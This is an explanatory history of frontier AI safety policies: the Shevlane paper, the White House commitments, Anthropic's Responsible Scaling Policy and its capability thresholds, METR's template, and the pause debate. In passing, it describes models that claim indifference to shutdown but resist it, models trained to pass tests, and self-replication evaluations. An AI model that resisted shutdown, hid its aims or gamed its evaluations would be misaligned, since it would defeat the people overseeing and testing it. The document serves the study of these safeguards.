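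A developer would ask both whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it would tend to. The second question is harder to answer because a model may, for example, say it doesn't mind being shut down but resist when it gets a real chance. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it had harmful aims of its own.

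The paper recommended that a developer delay a planned training run, or pause one in progress, if it got "sufficiently concerning evaluation results". The developer could then study the problem, change its training methods or train a weaker model. The paper didn't define "sufficiently", but it advised developers to make pauses easier by having other work ready for idle chips and by not promising customers or investors a particular model by a particular date. In a more mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

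Shevlane and colleagues also explained how testing could go wrong. Developers might train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Publishing good results might alert rivals to a coming product and make them rush. One solution was for developers to tell each other only when a model had passed certain "dangerous capability thresholds", set high enough to reveal little else.

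The paper recommended that every frontier developer write an internal policy for running these tests and responding to the results, and Anthropic had such a policy four months later.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to consider whether models could copy themselves, an ability ARC had tested for in GPT-4. Eight more companies joined in September.

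The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Overall power was about as hard to measure as the pause letter's trigger, and the companies themselves would decide which models qualified. The companies also promised much less than the letter had called for. They had to test and secure each qualifying model and report publicly on its abilities and limits, but they did not have to delay it, whatever the tests showed.

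Still, a government had now persuaded direct competitors to agree to test for the same list of dangers. The commitments were to last until regulation covered largely the same issues.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, tied levels of model capability to required responses. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels.

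| Level | Abilities | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be much use; Claude 2 was at this level | Publish model cards, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and secure the weights against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Secure the weights against criminals and terrorists before training; before use, expert testers must fail to get seriously dangerous help |
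| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Anthropic would define this level before training an ASL-3 model |

The trigger for self-replication was a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks. The misuse trigger was vaguer because Anthropic didn't define a "substantial" increase in risk. It did say that the increase was relative to search engines and textbooks, not other companies' language models, so it couldn't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. But it remained difficult to tell whether a model had reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

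The policy also dealt with the danger of passing a threshold between tests. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power, which takes account of better training methods, increased fourfold. It aimed to design tests that gave a warning at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which the real danger began. If the warning comes at $T$, the danger begins at $6T$. A model just below $T$ passes, and Anthropic tests it again just below $4T$, when it should fail but still be safe:

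$$T < 4T < 6T.$$

If Anthropic tested only after eightfold increases, the model could reach almost $8T$ before anyone noticed.

The margin is smaller than it looks, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from existing models. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its answers. If a similar discovery made a model at $4T$ perform like one at $8T$, that model would already be past the danger point. Anthropic therefore also promised to repeat its tests every three months.

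If a model failed and the next level's security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the real threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

However, Anthropic judged its own compliance. It could decide that a test had been too cautious, replace it and continue. The board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with the power to choose some directors. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI.

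A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, turned the approach into a general template with five parts. It wanted these policies to appeal both to people who sought a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests worked, development would stop when the danger was real and continue otherwise. ARC Evals also hoped that companies' experience with their own policies would help governments write better rules.

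### Who influenced whom?

These texts are similar enough to suggest a single tradition, but the evidence for some of the links is much better than for others.

| Text | Earlier idea or work | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| The pause letter | Altman's February essay | The letter quotes it |
| The paper by Shevlane and colleagues | ARC's tests of GPT-4, model cards, and the 2018 and 2020 reports led by Miles Brundage | Citations; six of the 21 authors had also worked on the 2020 report |
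| Anthropic's policy | Biosafety levels, ARC Evals and the White House commitments | Anthropic acknowledged all three |
| METR's template | The work of Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky | METR credited Christiano with much of the content and Karnofsky with help on framing |
| All four | Bostrom's tripwires | Mostly resemblance; the letter cites his book, but only on AI's risks |
| All four | The OpenAI Charter's trigger for assisting a rival | Resemblance |

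Christiano is the clearest connection. He led alignment research on language models at OpenAI before founding ARC in 2021. Karnofsky based his August 2022 essay heavily on conversations with Christiano and two others. Christiano co-wrote the May 2023 paper, as did three others whom Karnofsky had thanked for comments on his drafts. Anthropic and ARC Evals both credited Christiano in September. It is harder to tell which ideas began with him and which with Karnofsky.

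Many others had moved between these organisations. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, had also worked at OpenAI. Shevlane had studied the release of GPT-2 for his doctorate before he joined DeepMind. These moves made it easy for ideas to spread, but they don't show that anyone took the idea of a threshold from the Charter.

The pause letter probably didn't inspire the May paper, whose authors had already discussed the subject at two events in February. Later accounts can also make the history look neater than it was. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, says Shevlane and colleagues explained how tests should inform "responsible scaling decisions", but they hadn't used that term.

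### A sound pause or a licence to continue?

Supporters of the new policies, including some of Anthropic's staff, argued in late 2023 that the policies were a better kind of pause. They said that anyone who wants a pause has to say when it should end, and that a good policy specifies this in advance. They also argued that companies would find it easier to give up possible future profits than to stop work immediately, and that once most companies had agreed, governments could impose the same rules on the rest.

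Many people who wanted an immediate pause thought developers had already gone too far. They objected that if a company stops only until it believes its model is safe, competition pushes it to avoid stopping and to restart early. They wanted developers to prove to outsiders that the next system was safe before building it. Amodei said in a podcast interview that Anthropic's plan would slow the company down only where there was a specific, critical danger. Supporters saw this as the plan's great advantage, but critics took it as permission to continue development in all other cases.

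Another objection was that a reassuring test result doesn't prove a model is safe. ARC's tests of GPT-4 had the same limitation. Anthropic admitted that nobody could yet determine the upper limit of a model's abilities. Supporters replied that developers could set thresholds well below the dangerous level and keep their strongest models away from the public.

In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, a critic who had worked on AI standards complained that people had rushed to promote the policies globally and had presented them with too little humility. ARC Evals partly accepted this kind of criticism. In October it removed its description of the policies as a "pragmatic middle ground", after some readers worried that ARC Evals would seem to consider a conditional pause a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the whole world could reliably achieve one. ARC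 Evals noted that its staff held different views on pauses.

Supporters were right that voluntary policies could lead to regulation. California's law on frontier frameworks, which took effect in January 2026, came from Scott Wiener, a state senator who was already discussing responsible scaling in September 2023. It applies to large companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and companies that sign its code of practice must write a framework, give it to the Commission and, where necessary, publish a summary. Both systems largely leave developers to choose their own capability thresholds. Critics were also right about the pressure on a company acting alone. Anthropic weakened the commitment that *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the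 British government, had called perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that policy with version 3.0, "a comprehensive rewrite" according to the copy of its update page on Longterm Wiki, and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
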